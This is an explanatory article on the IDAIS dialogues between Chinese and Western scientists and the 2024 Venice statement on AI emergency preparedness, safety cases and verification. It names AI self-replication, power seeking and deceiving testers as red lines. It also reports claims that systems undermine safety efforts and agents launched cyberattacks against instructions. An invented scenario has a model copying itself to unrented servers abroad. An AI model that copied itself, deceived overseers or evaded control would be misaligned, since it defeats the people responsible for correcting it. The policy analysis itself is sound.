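# The 2024 Venice proposal for international AI emergency preparedness agreements

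## The scientists' dialogues before Venice, 2023 to early 2024

In September 2024, Chinese, Western and Singaporean scientists and policy experts signed the "Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good", known as the Venice statement. They asked states to set up national AI safety authorities that would agree in advance how to report and respond to severe AI incidents. Experts from rival powers seldom agree on proposals this specific.

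The group met as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and moved to Beijing in March 2024. Venice was the third meeting. A fifth has since been held in London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Much of what the scientists proposed in Venice originated at the Ditchley and Beijing meetings.

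### Who runs the dialogues, and how

IDAIS is a Track II dialogue, meaning talks between people from rival countries who do not represent their governments. Joseph Montville of the US State Department introduced the term in 1981 to distinguish such talks from "track one", the official diplomacy of governments. Practitioners have since added an intermediate category, Track 1.5, which *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, a primer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, defines as informal meetings of officials and outside experts. Participants in Track II talks cannot commit their states to anything, but the talks can continue when official relations are poor, and they occasionally become official. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of a Track II channel.

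Fynn Heide, one of the organisers of IDAIS, also co-wrote a manual for such events, published on the same day as the Ditchley statement. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) advised organisers to run the meeting as a joint inquiry rather than a negotiation, to keep confidential who said what, and to invite people from third countries so that the event would look less like a contest between the United States and China. They favoured publishing a joint text afterwards because American and Chinese developers might each hold back on safety, expecting the other to do nothing, and a public record of concern among experts on both sides would weaken that expectation. They also warned that a dialogue could do harm if participants leaked know-how about building stronger systems or officials saw the meeting as an unauthorised attempt at foreign policy. The evidence for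 this advice is thin (three earlier cases, handbooks on resolving violent conflicts, and their own judgement), and they acknowledged its limits. They expected Chinese participants to be closer to their government than American participants are to theirs, which may restrict what the Chinese participants can say but also gives their views a shorter path to officials.

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting, according to IDAIS. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined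 them for the Beijing meeting.

Heide and Conor McGurk worked on the Ditchley meeting with FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, and then founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. The forum was a "fiscally sponsored project" of FAR.AI, an arrangement in which a new organisation operates under an established charity's legal status and uses its administrative services. The forum began to separate from FAR.AI in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, and had finished by May 2025, when FAR.AI published *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the new organisation's board in a personal capacity.

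Philanthropists fund the forum, which says it takes no money from corporate AI labs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $500,000 for IDAIS in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Good Ventures reports two grants to the forum, totalling $1,167,513, on the recommendation of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The Packard Foundation's grant listing, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, shows later grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Guest and colleagues had urged organisers to find non-partisan funders, with the Cold War's Pugwash conferences in mind. Those conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because Americans thought one donor sympathetic to communism. IDAIS has no such donor, but Tallinn and Open Philanthropy give money in this field because they think advanced AI may be dangerous. A sceptic could fairly object that the dialogues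 began from their funders' premise.

A meeting lasts two or three days. The scientists first discuss technical risks and possible remedies among themselves, then draft a consensus statement, and finally present it to officials, former officials or executives. Because officials don't help write the statement, it is easy for them to come and listen, but outsiders can't readily tell how much of it they accept.

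### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first meeting ran from 18 to 20 October 2023 and brought together more than 20 scientists and governance experts, only some of whom signed the closing statement, according to Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute. Gardels's essay for the magazine Noema, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, mistakenly places the meeting at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI summit less than two weeks later. The scientists had that summit in view when they released their statement on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. The statement appeared with 19 signatures in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

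The signatories wrote that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They feared that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that later systems might escape human control. They first asked governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including copies and derivatives of open-source models, and to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. They also wanted developers to submit to independent audits of their security and their models, and to give the authorities risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave during outside testing and after release. Auditors could check these predictions against what the systems did, and repeated errors would suggest that a developer did not understand its model well.

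They also asked for "clear red lines", meaning capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should have or show. A system that crossed one would have to be shut down at once, along with every copy, and governments would cooperate to preserve the capacity to do so. Russell said that if developers cannot show in advance that their systems are safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems".

The group did not say where any of the lines lay or explain how a government would shut down every copy of a model whose files people had already downloaded, which is the hard case for a rule that covers open-source systems. It was more specific about funding, asking leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. In the Ditchley text, the signatories also called AI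 safety a "global public good", the phrase that later gave the Venice statement its title, and said that it deserves public and private investment and that everyone should share its advances.

### Beijing, March 2024

Five months later the group met again at the Aman Summer Palace in Beijing, on 10 and 11 March 2024. The co-host was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Guest and colleagues describe as a quasi-government organisation, with money from the central and municipal governments, and one of the country's leading developers of advanced models. This time the scientists did say where the lines lay. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they proposed five, and described the list as open to additions:

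- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
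- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other lines.

The wording matters for enforcement. The signatories ruled out even the ability to replicate, carry out cyberattacks or deceive, which testers can look for before a developer releases a model. They defined power seeking by conduct, which may only become apparent once a system is in use. The other lines depend on the one against deception, because a model that could reliably mislead its testers could pass every other test. None of the lines sets a numerical threshold, and two regulators could interpret "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" quite differently. The signatories knew this and asked for methods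 of testing for each line before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing it.

Registration again headed the list of measures, and now covered training runs, the long computations that produce a model, as well as finished models. The thresholds for registration could be set in computing power or capability. Registration was meant to show governments the most advanced AI within their borders and give them "levers" to stop dangerous models from being distributed and run. National regulators would adopt matching requirements, and developers would carry the burden of proof, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The boldest measure would make a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of whether its rules met the common standard. That would give governments a selfish reason to regulate. It would also require the United States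 and China to let outsiders judge their regulators and to accept a penalty if the judgment was poor, and the signatories did not explain why either would agree.

The Beijing text omits the Ditchley statement's rule that crossing a red line means immediate shutdown, as well as its provision for tracking incidents. Instead, it calls in general terms for multilateral institutions with "enforcement mechanisms".

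The list of signatories had also changed. Of the 24 people who signed, 11 were among the 19 who had signed at Ditchley. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, highlighted two new names in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. They were Zhang Peng, the head of the AI company Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, neither of whom had previously voiced major concern about the risks of frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day. Concordia AI added that the statement had no binding requirements, so their companies had promised nothing. Nobody from a Western AI company signed. Signatories did not always support every figure in the text. Zhang Hongjiang, the Beijing academy's founding chairman, had signed both calls for a third of research budgets, but when speaking for himself later that March he proposed at least 10 or 15 per cent.

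On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* describes their presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement" of the forum and its results. A later New York Times article, *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’*, also mentions the briefing. This part of the meeting was Track 1.5 by NTI's definitions.

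The session's importance is harder to judge, because none of these accounts names an official and the report of enthusiasm comes from the hosts. Less than two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who had represented China at Bletchley, gave a speech on AI governance in Beijing. Wu spoke of AI's potential to threaten humanity's common interests, but according to AI Safety in China he revealed no new official position. The Chinese government had allowed the meeting and sent people to hear the results, but Wu's speech shows no sign that it had adopted them.

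### Governments in mid-2024

The official process had started at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where the countries attending, including China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the declaration recognised a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI. Robert Trager, an Oxford professor who later signed the Beijing statement, said in Oxford Sparks' *Leading AI nations convene for day one of the UK AI Summit* (2023) that the countries had principles but no roadmap for cooperation. The countries also backed an international report on the science of AI risk, for which Britain commissioned Bengio, one of the IDAIS convenors, as the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) records.

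At the time of the summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests and studies advanced AI but usually cannot regulate it. Japan and Singapore followed in the first half of 2024, while China had no counterpart yet. Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of Singapore's institute, was among the signatories in Beijing.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments used language closer to the scientists' own. According to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, 27 governments and the European Union agreed to identify thresholds at which the risks from a model would be unacceptable without safeguards. They deferred setting the thresholds, and China did not sign. As the summit opened, leading AI scientists said that progress since Bletchley was insufficient, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still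 need to wake up to AI risks* (2024).

The United States and China were also talking directly. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2023 to set up a dialogue on AI. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China*, published in spring 2024, listed the pursuit of intergovernmental talks and the signing of the Bletchley Declaration among China's diplomatic moves on AI. Delegations from the two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued separate accounts of the meeting, with no joint text.

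If a laboratory had found one of its models copying itself without permission that summer, no government would have had a duty to tell another, even though the Beijing signatories had declared that this must never happen. The new institutes could not order a shutdown, and Washington and Beijing had no agreed procedure for such a case. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who signed the Ditchley, Beijing and Venice statements, raised a similar problem with The New York Times in September 2024, asking "who are you going to call?" if someone detected models starting to improve themselves. The organisers had asked the Venice meeting to work out how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

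## What the Venice statement proposed in September 2024

The third meeting ran from 5 to 8 September 2024 at the Casa dei Tre Oci in Venice. The billionaire Nicolas Berggruen owns the building, and his think tank, the Berggruen Institute, hosted the meeting with the Safe AI Forum. According to IDAIS, the scientists spent the first day on how to spot dangerous capabilities early, what AI safety institutes could do, how countries might check one another's claims, and which international bodies they would need. The consensus statement came out of those sessions. Policymakers and other guests joined on the second day to hear the proposals and discuss how to get states to adopt them. The group released the statement on 16 September, the day The New York Times reported on it.

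### Who signed

A little over thirty people signed (published lists differ by a name or two). They included the three Turing Award winners, Bengio, Yao and Hinton, though Hinton took part remotely. Among the Chinese signatories were Wang Zhongyuan, the director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI; and two researchers from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, who had signed in Beijing, did not sign this time, but his company's chief scientist, Tang Jie, did. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, became the first researcher at a leading Western AI developer to sign an IDAIS statement.

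Several signatories had held public office. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland and a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Fu Ying was a senior Chinese diplomat. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The signatories closest to being serving officials were from Singapore. Kwok-Yan Lam of its AI safety institute signed again, and so did Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of the state's Infocomm Media Development Authority. IDAIS lists nobody with a post in the American government or a Chinese ministry.

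Robinson, Cuéllar and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European standards committee for AI, attended the second day, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). All three signed, so they probably endorsed a text that others had written. Another six signatories worked for the Safe AI Forum, FAR.AI or the Berggruen Institute, so nearly a fifth of the signatories came from the organisers and hosts.

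### The first step and the long-term aim

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) praised the two AI summits and the new safety institutes but said that states "must go further than they do today". As a first step, it asked each state to develop authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within its jurisdiction. These authorities would together draw up a global contingency plan for severe incidents. The statement also called for states to create, in the longer term, an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could pose global catastrophic risks.

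Governments would give up far more under the second request than under the first. The first leaves every state in control of its own companies and commits it only to watching them, warning others and planning ahead. Under the second, a state would have to accept that some models are off limits to its developers, and perhaps to its military. The signatories gave no date or condition for moving from one to the other, and they did not design the regime. The emergency preparedness agreement is part of the first request, so governments could join it while disagreeing about whether to ban anything. They could also disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive, because the signatories wanted states to agree on preparations "regardless of their development timescale".

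The English phrase "develop authorities" could mean creating new agencies or new legal powers. The official Chinese translation, which Tsinghua AIR published alongside the English, makes clear that it means agencies. It describes states setting up "departments" (*bumen*) able to monitor and respond, and later calls them regulators. In either reading, the signatories wanted bodies with more power than the existing institutes had. A government might enlarge its institute, give the task to an existing regulator or create a new body. The statement does not favour any of these options or list the powers such a body would need.

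The scientists also asked states to "carve out" AI safety as an area of academic and technical cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities. This had some diplomatic basis, since the Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi and the American national security adviser Jake Sullivan had agreed in late August to hold a second round of talks on AI "at an appropriate time", according to AI Safety in China. Safety and capabilities are harder to separate in practice, though, because a good test of whether a model can help to build a biological weapon also shows how capable the model is. A government may not want its rival to have either the test or the results.

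### Inside the emergency preparedness agreement

The agreement would rely on a new international body that brings the national authorities together. The body would help them develop and audit safety regulations across jurisdictions, and it "would ensure" that states adopt a minimal set of measures. "Ensure" is a strong word for a body with no membership rule, voting procedure or budget, and any power it had would have to come from its members.

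The first measure is registration and disclosure. A developer tells its national authority that a model exists and supplies some information about it, so that the authority knows what is being built or run in its territory before anything goes wrong. The Venice text leaves out the Beijing proposal's thresholds for registration and its inclusion of training runs. However, its passage on verification says that states might one day check each other's "declarations of significant training runs", so the drafters evidently still had training in mind.

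Developers would report incidents to authorities, and authorities would report them to one another. The signatories did not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a paper that compares Chinese and American rules, describes a later Californian law that gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

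New York has also passed a reporting law, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Under both laws, reports go to a domestic government, whereas the Venice agreement would also need them to be sent abroad.

A tripwire is a sign, fixed in advance, that sets off an agreed response when someone observes it. Agreeing on it beforehand matters because a government in a crisis has reasons to wait, such as embarrassment or the hope that the problem will go away. The statement doesn't define the term or give examples, though The New York Times mentioned systems that copy themselves or intentionally deceive their creators. The Chinese translation renders the word as "early-warning trigger points" in one place and "early-warning mechanisms" in another. Both are close to a separate term in the statement, the early-warning threshold, which is a level of capability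 suggesting that a model may be close to crossing a red line. In English the two terms seem distinct, since a model that passes a threshold faces stricter scrutiny at home, while a tripwire would set off the international response.

Contingency plans would specify what each authority does next. The statement has no equivalent of the Ditchley rule on immediate shutdown. The only shutdown it includes is automatic and applies when someone operates a model outside its intended environment.

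The summary and the detailed proposal also differ slightly. In the summary, the authorities commit to all of these measures. In the detailed version, the international body would ensure a minimal set that includes registration, disclosure and tripwires, while "experts and safety authorities" establish the incident reporting and contingency plans. The list of minimum measures is open-ended, so the difference may be loose drafting. But a government that wants to commit to less could read the detailed version as making the emergency measures optional.

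For enforcement, the signatories suggested that states could use incentives and penalties on one another, "such as conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards". This is weaker than the Beijing demand because it is only an example of what states might do. A trade penalty might persuade a mid-sized exporting country to keep an honest register. It would have less effect on the United States or China, whose markets other countries need, and it would work far too slowly to help once a dangerous model is out of control.

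### What the other two proposals add

The second proposal, a "safety assurance framework", would supply much of the information authorities need to warn their neighbours. Models below the early-warning thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The signatories wanted to build on AI companies' "responsible scaling policies", which are voluntary commitments to add safeguards as models become more capable, and to make those policies consistent with one another.

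The Venice statement relied on safety cases because its signatories considered testing too coarse to guarantee safety. Under the proposal, states should require third-party audits before release, with auditors given access to a developer's staff, systems and records. States "could" also require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. The weaker wording matters because an authority can use required approval to stop a problem that an audit would only reveal.

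Monitoring would continue after release, since AI systems that interact with users and with each other may behave in ways that did not appear in testing. The scientists proposed continuous automated assessment of models, central databases of incidents, and reports on where critical systems use AI. Automated checks would also confirm that the assumptions behind a safety case still held. This monitoring is the part of the framework most likely to provide warning of an emergency. National frameworks could vary, but states should make them comparable enough to recognise one another's results.

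The third proposal is about verification, meaning ways for one party to check another's claims without having to trust it. The signatories asked for a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to pay for independent research. The research would first look for ways to check a developer's test results and safeguards, and later for ways states could check each other. The methods might include outside audits, software that logs what a system has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The statement is again inconsistent about who should pay. The summary names governments and philanthropists, for the sake of independence, while the detailed version adds corporations.

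Verification was the least mature part of the plan. Nine months later, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still described the research as "nascent" and gave only rough estimates of which methods were feasible and how long they would take to develop. One method it examined was a limit on how fast AI chips can exchange data. A ban on a class of models would depend heavily on such tools, but an agreement to exchange warnings would need them less, because a government can act on a credible warning before anyone has proved it, as it would with a report of a disease outbreak.

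### An invented example

Suppose a company in country A plans its largest training run so far and registers it with A's authority. The statement clearly calls for registration, but it does not specify the size at which registration becomes compulsory or what information the company must hand over. The signatories also did not say whether country B's authority may see the entry. If it may not, B could first learn of the model on the day it receives a warning about it.

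Halfway through training, the model completes eight of the ten steps it would need to copy itself to another server. Country A has set its early-warning threshold at seven, so the company must submit a safety case. Country A also requires approval from independent experts, which the statement permits. The signatories wanted comparable frameworks but proposed no numbers, so Country B might have set its threshold at nine and required nothing from the company. The experts approve the model, and the company releases it to customers in both countries.

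Three weeks later, engineers in A find a copy of the model on servers that nobody rented for it. Network records suggest that it has sent another copy to B. The two authorities had agreed to treat unauthorised copying as a tripwire, so A should now warn B. But someone has to confirm the evidence first, and the statement does not specify whether that is the company, A's authority or the international body. It also sets no deadline. A could spend two weeks investigating, because a warning could damage its reputation and its company's share price.

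A's officials must also decide how much to reveal. B needs enough technical detail to find the copy, but the same detail might expose a weakness in A's data centres or help B's developers. The New York Times reported that the group wanted governments to be able to communicate about risks without making companies share proprietary information with competitors. The published text has no rule for this. Its closest provision is a request for research into "privacy-preserving and secure" verification.

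B's authority now has to judge whether the warning is honest or a ploy to make it disconnect a rival's data centre. A good contingency plan would already name the officials on each side, the evidence A must send, and how many hours B has to isolate the servers. The signatories left the authorities to write that plan, and did not say who could declare an emergency or order a private company to shut a model down, or what A could do if B refused.

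Of these gaps, the missing thresholds are the easiest to defend, because any figure for computing power or capability would have dated quickly. The group also had no mandate from any government, so it could hardly assign powers to officials. But it could have offered at least a model answer in 2024 on who may declare an emergency and how soon one country must tell another, since neither question depends on the state of the technology. Governments would also find these questions the hardest to agree on, so leaving them out probably made the statement easier to sign.

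### The version that Noema printed

Noema, the Berggruen Institute's magazine, published the three recommendations in a slightly different form. Gardels, its editor-in-chief, presented them as the full text, but they appear to come from an earlier draft. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Version in Noema | Final statement |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the research funds | "a third of AI research and development" | "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development |
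| What a safety case must do | show "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner" | give "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe |
| International work on national regulations | "eventual auditing" | "auditing" |
| Engineers' duty to the public | states could help by "mandating" it | states could help by "stipulating" it |

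The Venice statement dropped the figure of one third, which had appeared in both earlier statements. People who agree on a direction but not on an amount often settle on a phrase like "a significant fraction", and Zhang Hongjiang had already favoured a lower figure. The demand had also changed. The earlier third was to come out of developers' and governments' own budgets, whereas the Noema version has independent funds growing to a third of AI research and development, which would move an enormous sum out of the companies' control. Some signatories may have accepted the old request but objected to the new one, or an editor may simply have been wary of a number that nobody could justify. None of the signatories has explained the change publicly in these accounts.

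The new definition of a safety case is also odd, because engineers usually mean something broader by the term. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. It quotes a standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists quantitative risk analysis as one kind of evidence, along with test results, expert judgement, data from real use and explanations of a model's behaviour.

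The final statement seems to set a stricter standard than the Noema version because it equates a safety case with a quantitative analysis. But it doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, and it replaces the requirement of a low probability of harm with a requirement that scientists be convinced. Scientists disagree widely about the dangers of AI, so a regulator would still have to decide which of them must be convinced. The wording could suit both those who wanted mathematical guarantees and those who doubted that anyone could calculate a probability of catastrophe, though it may equally reflect hurried editing.

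Not all the changes weaken the text. Without the word "eventual", the auditing of national regulations sounds like a task for the near future, and "stipulating" a duty is hardly weaker than "mandating" one. The deletion of "eventual" is the only substantive change in the section on emergency preparedness. The group may have settled this proposal early because its members agreed on it, or because it left so much to governments that there was little to dispute.

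## Reception and routes of influence

The New York Times opened its report of 16 September with the scientists' call for a global system of oversight. Further down, Hadfield warned that there was no plan for reining in dangerous AI systems, wherever in the world they appeared, and asked whom to call if a catastrophe happened "six months from now".

A day later, Fortune published *AI could soon be beyond our control* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), which misdescribed the proposal. It presented the safety framework as pledges by developers, who would "vow" not to cross red lines, although the signatories wanted states to demand proof. It also confused the body that would organise registration and tripwires with the long-term regime that would stop anyone from building dangerous models, so readers could easily have concluded that tripwires were a project for the distant future. Futurism also covered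 the statement and quoted its opening warnings.

Gardels printed the recommendations at length in Noema, but he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which publishes the magazine and hosted the meeting. He called the text the "first-ever consensus" among leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good, although the group had already used that phrase at Ditchley. In China, Tsinghua AIR, which Zhang heads, republished an article from the organisers' own WeChat account. The article said the statement would go to policymakers in several countries.

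None of these articles quotes anyone who disagreed with the statement or reports a public argument about it. They also include no government responses, though governments may have replied privately.

### Ya-Qin Zhang's claim

In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice statement, Zhang said that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS's statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for their policies and regulations. He must have meant the earlier Ditchley and Beijing statements, because the announcement accompanied the Venice text. Zhang is an IDAIS convenor and made the claim in an organiser's announcement, so it needs independent support.

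To help judge whether the proposal influenced governments, one can ask whether officials could already have found the idea elsewhere, whether the proposal reached decision-makers, and whether officials or official texts credit it. Credit would be the best evidence, but its absence proves little, since governments often don't acknowledge the outsiders who influence them.

Some of the thinking behind IDAIS was circulating in China well before the first meeting. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, dates concern about AI safety among leading Chinese scientists to about 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who has lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper warning that a self-improving system would lead to catastrophe unless people took countermeasures. That September an expert committee of the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, asked developers to keep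 AI "always under human control". Xi Jinping used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the month of the Ditchley meeting. Xue, who later signed the Beijing and Venice statements, therefore had a route into Chinese policy before IDAIS existed, and ideas may have travelled from Chinese committees into the dialogues as easily as the other way.

The title of the Venice statement has a similar history. In July 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of influential policy advisers asked governments, in a report on "AI Safety as Global Public Goods", to fund tools for assessing risk and share them internationally. Two of the laboratory's researchers signed the Venice statement two months later. The phrase was already in the Ditchley text, so it may have gone from the dialogues to Shanghai and back.

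The Chinese official text most likely to reflect IDAIS's influence also dates from that July, four months after the Beijing meeting. At its Third Plenum, the Communist Party leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appears alongside provisions on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological threats, so the leadership seems to have had large-scale dangers to the public in mind. The timing fits Zhang's claim, but Sheehan links the government's stronger language to warnings from China's elite scientists in general. Official commentaries differed on whether the clause concerned the risks of frontier AI.

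Several participants could reach decision-makers. Chinese academics sit on government advisory bodies, and Sheehan thinks senior scientists often have more influence on policy in China than in the United States. An analyst told China Media Project that Yao is one of the computer scientists Chinese officials listen to most, and that Xi had written to congratulate him on twenty years of work in China.

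The same people gained an official platform in February 2025, when China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, name Yao, Xue and Fu Ying among its key figures. They write that a speech by Xi suggests the group "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking, but they suspect the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. This study and Sheehan's article both have ties to IDAIS, because the Carnegie Endowment published them and its president, Cuéllar, signed the Venice statement. Guest and Heide also wrote the 2023 manual on AI dialogues. Although these analysts are sympathetic, they make a weaker claim about influence than Zhang does.

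Zheng Nanning, a computer vision expert who had not signed the Ditchley, Beijing or Venice statements, lectured at the Politburo's 2025 study session on AI. The session still produced language close to the Venice proposal, on early warning and "emergency response systems". AI Safety in China considers it one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in a high-level Chinese document. Officials may have taken the idea from IDAIS, or they may have extended their existing planning for floods and epidemics to AI, as the Third Plenum had begun to do.

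Chinese experts also influence policy through standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says a safety framework from China's most influential AI standards body reflects how technical experts and policy advisers see the risks. A Chinese standards body has issued guidelines on AI emergency response, the subject closest to the Venice proposal, but they mention frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China.

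*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, comes closest to giving official credit. It lists the Ditchley and Beijing statements among texts that "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations", but doesn't identify the negotiations. It cites a paper on topics for American-Chinese dialogues. The paper's lead author, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice statement, so the source is not independent of the organisers.

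Zhang's claim is believable if he meant that officials read the statements. It remains unproven if he meant that they based policies on them.

### Where the people and ideas went next

IDAIS met for a fourth time in Shanghai in July 2025. The signatories wrote that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' safety efforts. They recommended that developers give assurances of safety, that an international body support verifiable red lines, and that researchers work on systems that are safe by design. They also presented the text to senior Chinese officials and executives. The recommendations on safety assurances and red lines came from the earlier statements, but emergency preparedness was no longer a headline recommendation. In the Chinese press, *“AI教父”辛顿、姚期智等科学家* (Gu, 2025) described the Beijing statement as the Shanghai text's predecessor and did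 not mention Venice.

The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, returned to preparedness. The full statement appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Its signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to set capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also called for arrangements between the leading AI countries to share information about threats, and gave the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination. The statement applies much of the Venice plan to cyberattacks and biological misuse rather than to every kind of severe AI incident.

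Red lines attracted a wider campaign than emergency plans did. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its individual signatories include Tang Jie, Adam Gleave and Isabella Duan, who had all signed in Venice. Jaan Tallinn, who had funded IDAIS, also signed, as did Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, which had recommended grants to the organisers. There were hundreds of other signatories, but the overlap suggests that support for the call came partly through an existing network as well as through the spread of an idea.

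Singapore's government worked more closely with the IDAIS scientists than any other government did. It organised meetings on priorities for safety research in April 2025 and May 2026, which led to two editions of the Singapore Consensus. All four IDAIS convenors sat on the steering committee for the second edition, as did Xue Lan and an official from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of government safety institutes, contributed to that edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It adds a heading on society's resilience to AI failures and misuse, and its priorities include shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents. This comes close to one part of the Venice proposal, but the contributors describe the consensus as "not a policy document", and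 it does not oblige governments to report anything.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that came out of the Bletchley summit. Britain commissioned him ten months before the Venice meeting. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the independent experts had full control of the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*), so it does not advocate the Venice proposal.

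Bengio now co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* reports that the panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and published their first report on 1 July 2026. Their work informs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva a few days later. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the United States took part only at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

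Other IDAIS signatories have had similar access. Xue and Max Tegmark, who signed at Ditchley, spoke on Capitol Hill in April 2026 at an event that Senator Bernie Sanders convened (Tsinghua University, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had launched cyberattacks contrary to their instructions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). A few weeks later, around 400 researchers were still asking for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

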